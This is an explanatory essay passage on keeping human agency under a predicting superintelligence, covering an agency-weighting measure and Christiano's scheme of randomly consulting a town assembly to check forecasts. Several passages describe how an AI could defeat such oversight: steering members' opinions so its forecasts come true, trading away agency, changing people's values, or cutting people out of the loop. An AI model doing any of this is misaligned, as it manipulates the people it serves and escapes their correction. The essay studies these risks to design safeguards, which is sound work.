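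The result was similar when the AI kept a fixed record of the person's original values, a remedy close to the one in *Agent Incentives*. That remedy removes the AI's incentive to change people but not the effect of its suggestions. The simulations don't show that prediction reduces anyone's power, because the nudges caused the loss. The simulated person also earned much more reward with the AI than without it, so people could lose nearly all their options while their lives seemed to improve.

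To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to measure people's agency separately from their other goals. They add up the value of the options open to a person, and after each action they give a lower weight to any option that has become less valuable:

Agency after an action = sum of (weight × new value) over all options

An option's weight is 1 if its value hasn't fallen and some chosen smaller number if it has. Suppose the river and the hill are each worth 5 to the assembly, for a total of 10. A year of building by the river raises that option to 9 and lowers the hill to 2. The plain sum rises to 11, an apparent improvement. If options that have lost value get a weight of 0, the total is 9, so the early building counts as a loss. The measure's weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between people closing off an option themselves and something else doing it for them. The total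 would be the same if the assembly had voted for the river and the builders had started the next day.

A commenter on the summary thinks no separate measure is needed, because people typically value having several good options, and an AI that learned human values would learn that one too. Mitelut replies that human values are flexible. An AI that weighs agency against other goals may gradually trade it away, and people whose values the AI has changed may not object.

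*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, regardless of who predicts whom or who acts first. By this standard, the assembly in the third design achieves the goal it votes for, but the superintelligence has set that goal. In the first design, the assembly sets its own goal and nearly always achieves it, but through the superintelligence's forecast rather than its own vote. The paper also points out that people can lose some control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, as people whose viewing habits come from a video service's rankings already have.

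### Members who stop deciding

A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* warns that even without manipulation, people might defer to a superintelligence instead of developing and keeping their own skills, including control over short-term urges. If the superintelligence always picks the town the members would have chosen, they have little reason to read the flood reports or argue about them.

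Nesov replies that people's decisions can still be worked out from their hypothetical histories. This shows that a superintelligence could find out what people would decide, but not that the real people would go on deciding anything. If the assembly's members came to follow the rule "approve whatever the superintelligence has built", they would have no preference of their own for it to predict. They would be like the person in front of the transparent boxes who does whatever is forecast. The superintelligence could correctly predict their approval whatever it built, so the need to be accurate would no longer limit what it could build.

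Nesov partly anticipates this in a reply to a commenter on the 2024 post, asking how a superintelligence would know what someone decides if that person waits to be told. Hypothetical histories would help, since members can't defer to a superintelligence in a history without one. But the histories begin with actual people, so if generations grow up without practice in making hard choices, the collection will contain fewer well-considered decisions.

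### Asking the assembly one time in a hundred

If the superintelligence sometimes asked people what to do, they could keep some practice at choosing and check its forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes such a safeguard in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post republished on the website Arbital. Before each action, the system tosses a heavily biased coin. If it comes up heads, which might happen 0.001% of the time, the system asks a human. Either way, it acts on its forecast of what the human would eventually say if asked.

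Because the human rarely has to answer, they can think for hours about a decision that the machine made in seconds. Christiano suggests that a whole democracy could take the human's place. The superintelligence would then predict a careful decision, which might be better than one people actually made in a hurry.

A single town would provide little data for such a scheme, so suppose the superintelligence makes 10,000 decisions a year for the assembly, on matters such as schools and bus routes. At a 1% rate, 100 of these go to a real vote. If 5% of the forecasts are wrong, the votes should reveal about five mistakes and leave about 495 uncorrected among the other 9,900 decisions.

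The 100 votes provide a representative sample. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that if the system can't predict which cases will go to a human, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the rest. The system therefore can't forecast carefully only in the cases someone will check. The random draw that selects those cases has to come after the forecast, as with the coin toss at the foot of the stairs.

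The sample is small, though, so five mistakes in 100 votes are compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 11%. Even if all 100 votes matched, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or about 300 wrong decisions a year. Mistakes confined to a rare subject are even harder to find. If the superintelligence misjudges the assembly only on cemeteries, and 20 decisions a year concern them, the chance that at least one of those decisions goes to a vote that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. It would take 299 such decisions to raise that chance above 95%.

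For any one decision, consultation adds very little to the power of the vote. Suppose the town itself is one of the 10,000 decisions, the forecast is right 95% of the time for either kind of assembly, and a vote is binding whenever the coin calls for one. Then:

Effect of changing the vote alone: 1% × 100 points = 1 point

Effect of changing the decision rule: 99% × 90 points + 1% × 100 points = 90.1 points

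In Christiano's own version, the first figure is zero because the system acts on its forecast even when it asks. The answer only improves later forecasts, so it can still affect later decisions through ordinary cause and effect.

Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce the rate to zero. The system may need examples to learn from, and people who are never asked may forget what they are supposed to be doing. A rate of 1% would give the assembly about two votes a week, which is reasonable practice. At 0.001%, it would vote about once in ten years. A thousand assemblies could supply the examples together, but each would get no more practice.

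The 1% rate is least effective against the third design. A superintelligence that has spent the year choosing which speakers the members hear can let them vote on as many decisions as they like, and every vote will match its forecast. Votes on randomly chosen decisions reveal wrong forecasts, but not forecasts that came true because the superintelligence steered the members. To detect steering, someone independent would have to choose what the members hear before some of the votes. Even then, the members would still hold opinions that the superintelligence had shaped on other occasions.

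The method in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) requires that the forecast not influence the person who supplies the correct answer, so the forecast has to stay sealed until the answer is in. Dai first thought that this would make self-confirming forecasts impossible. Alex Turner objected that the answer still comes from the physical world, which a capable enough system might find a way to influence. Dai then concluded that developers would need "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that tries to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence on the answers, even if it does.

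In his post on Arbital, Christiano also grants that a system determined to cut people out would have many chances to do so, even with the coin. Random consultation mostly helps keep a cooperative superintelligence's forecasts close to what people want in decisions that are numerous, small and easy to reverse. It suits bus routes better than the choice of a town's site, where a mistake may last for centuries. For a town's site, the assembly could insist on a consultation rate of 100%, with no building until after the vote.
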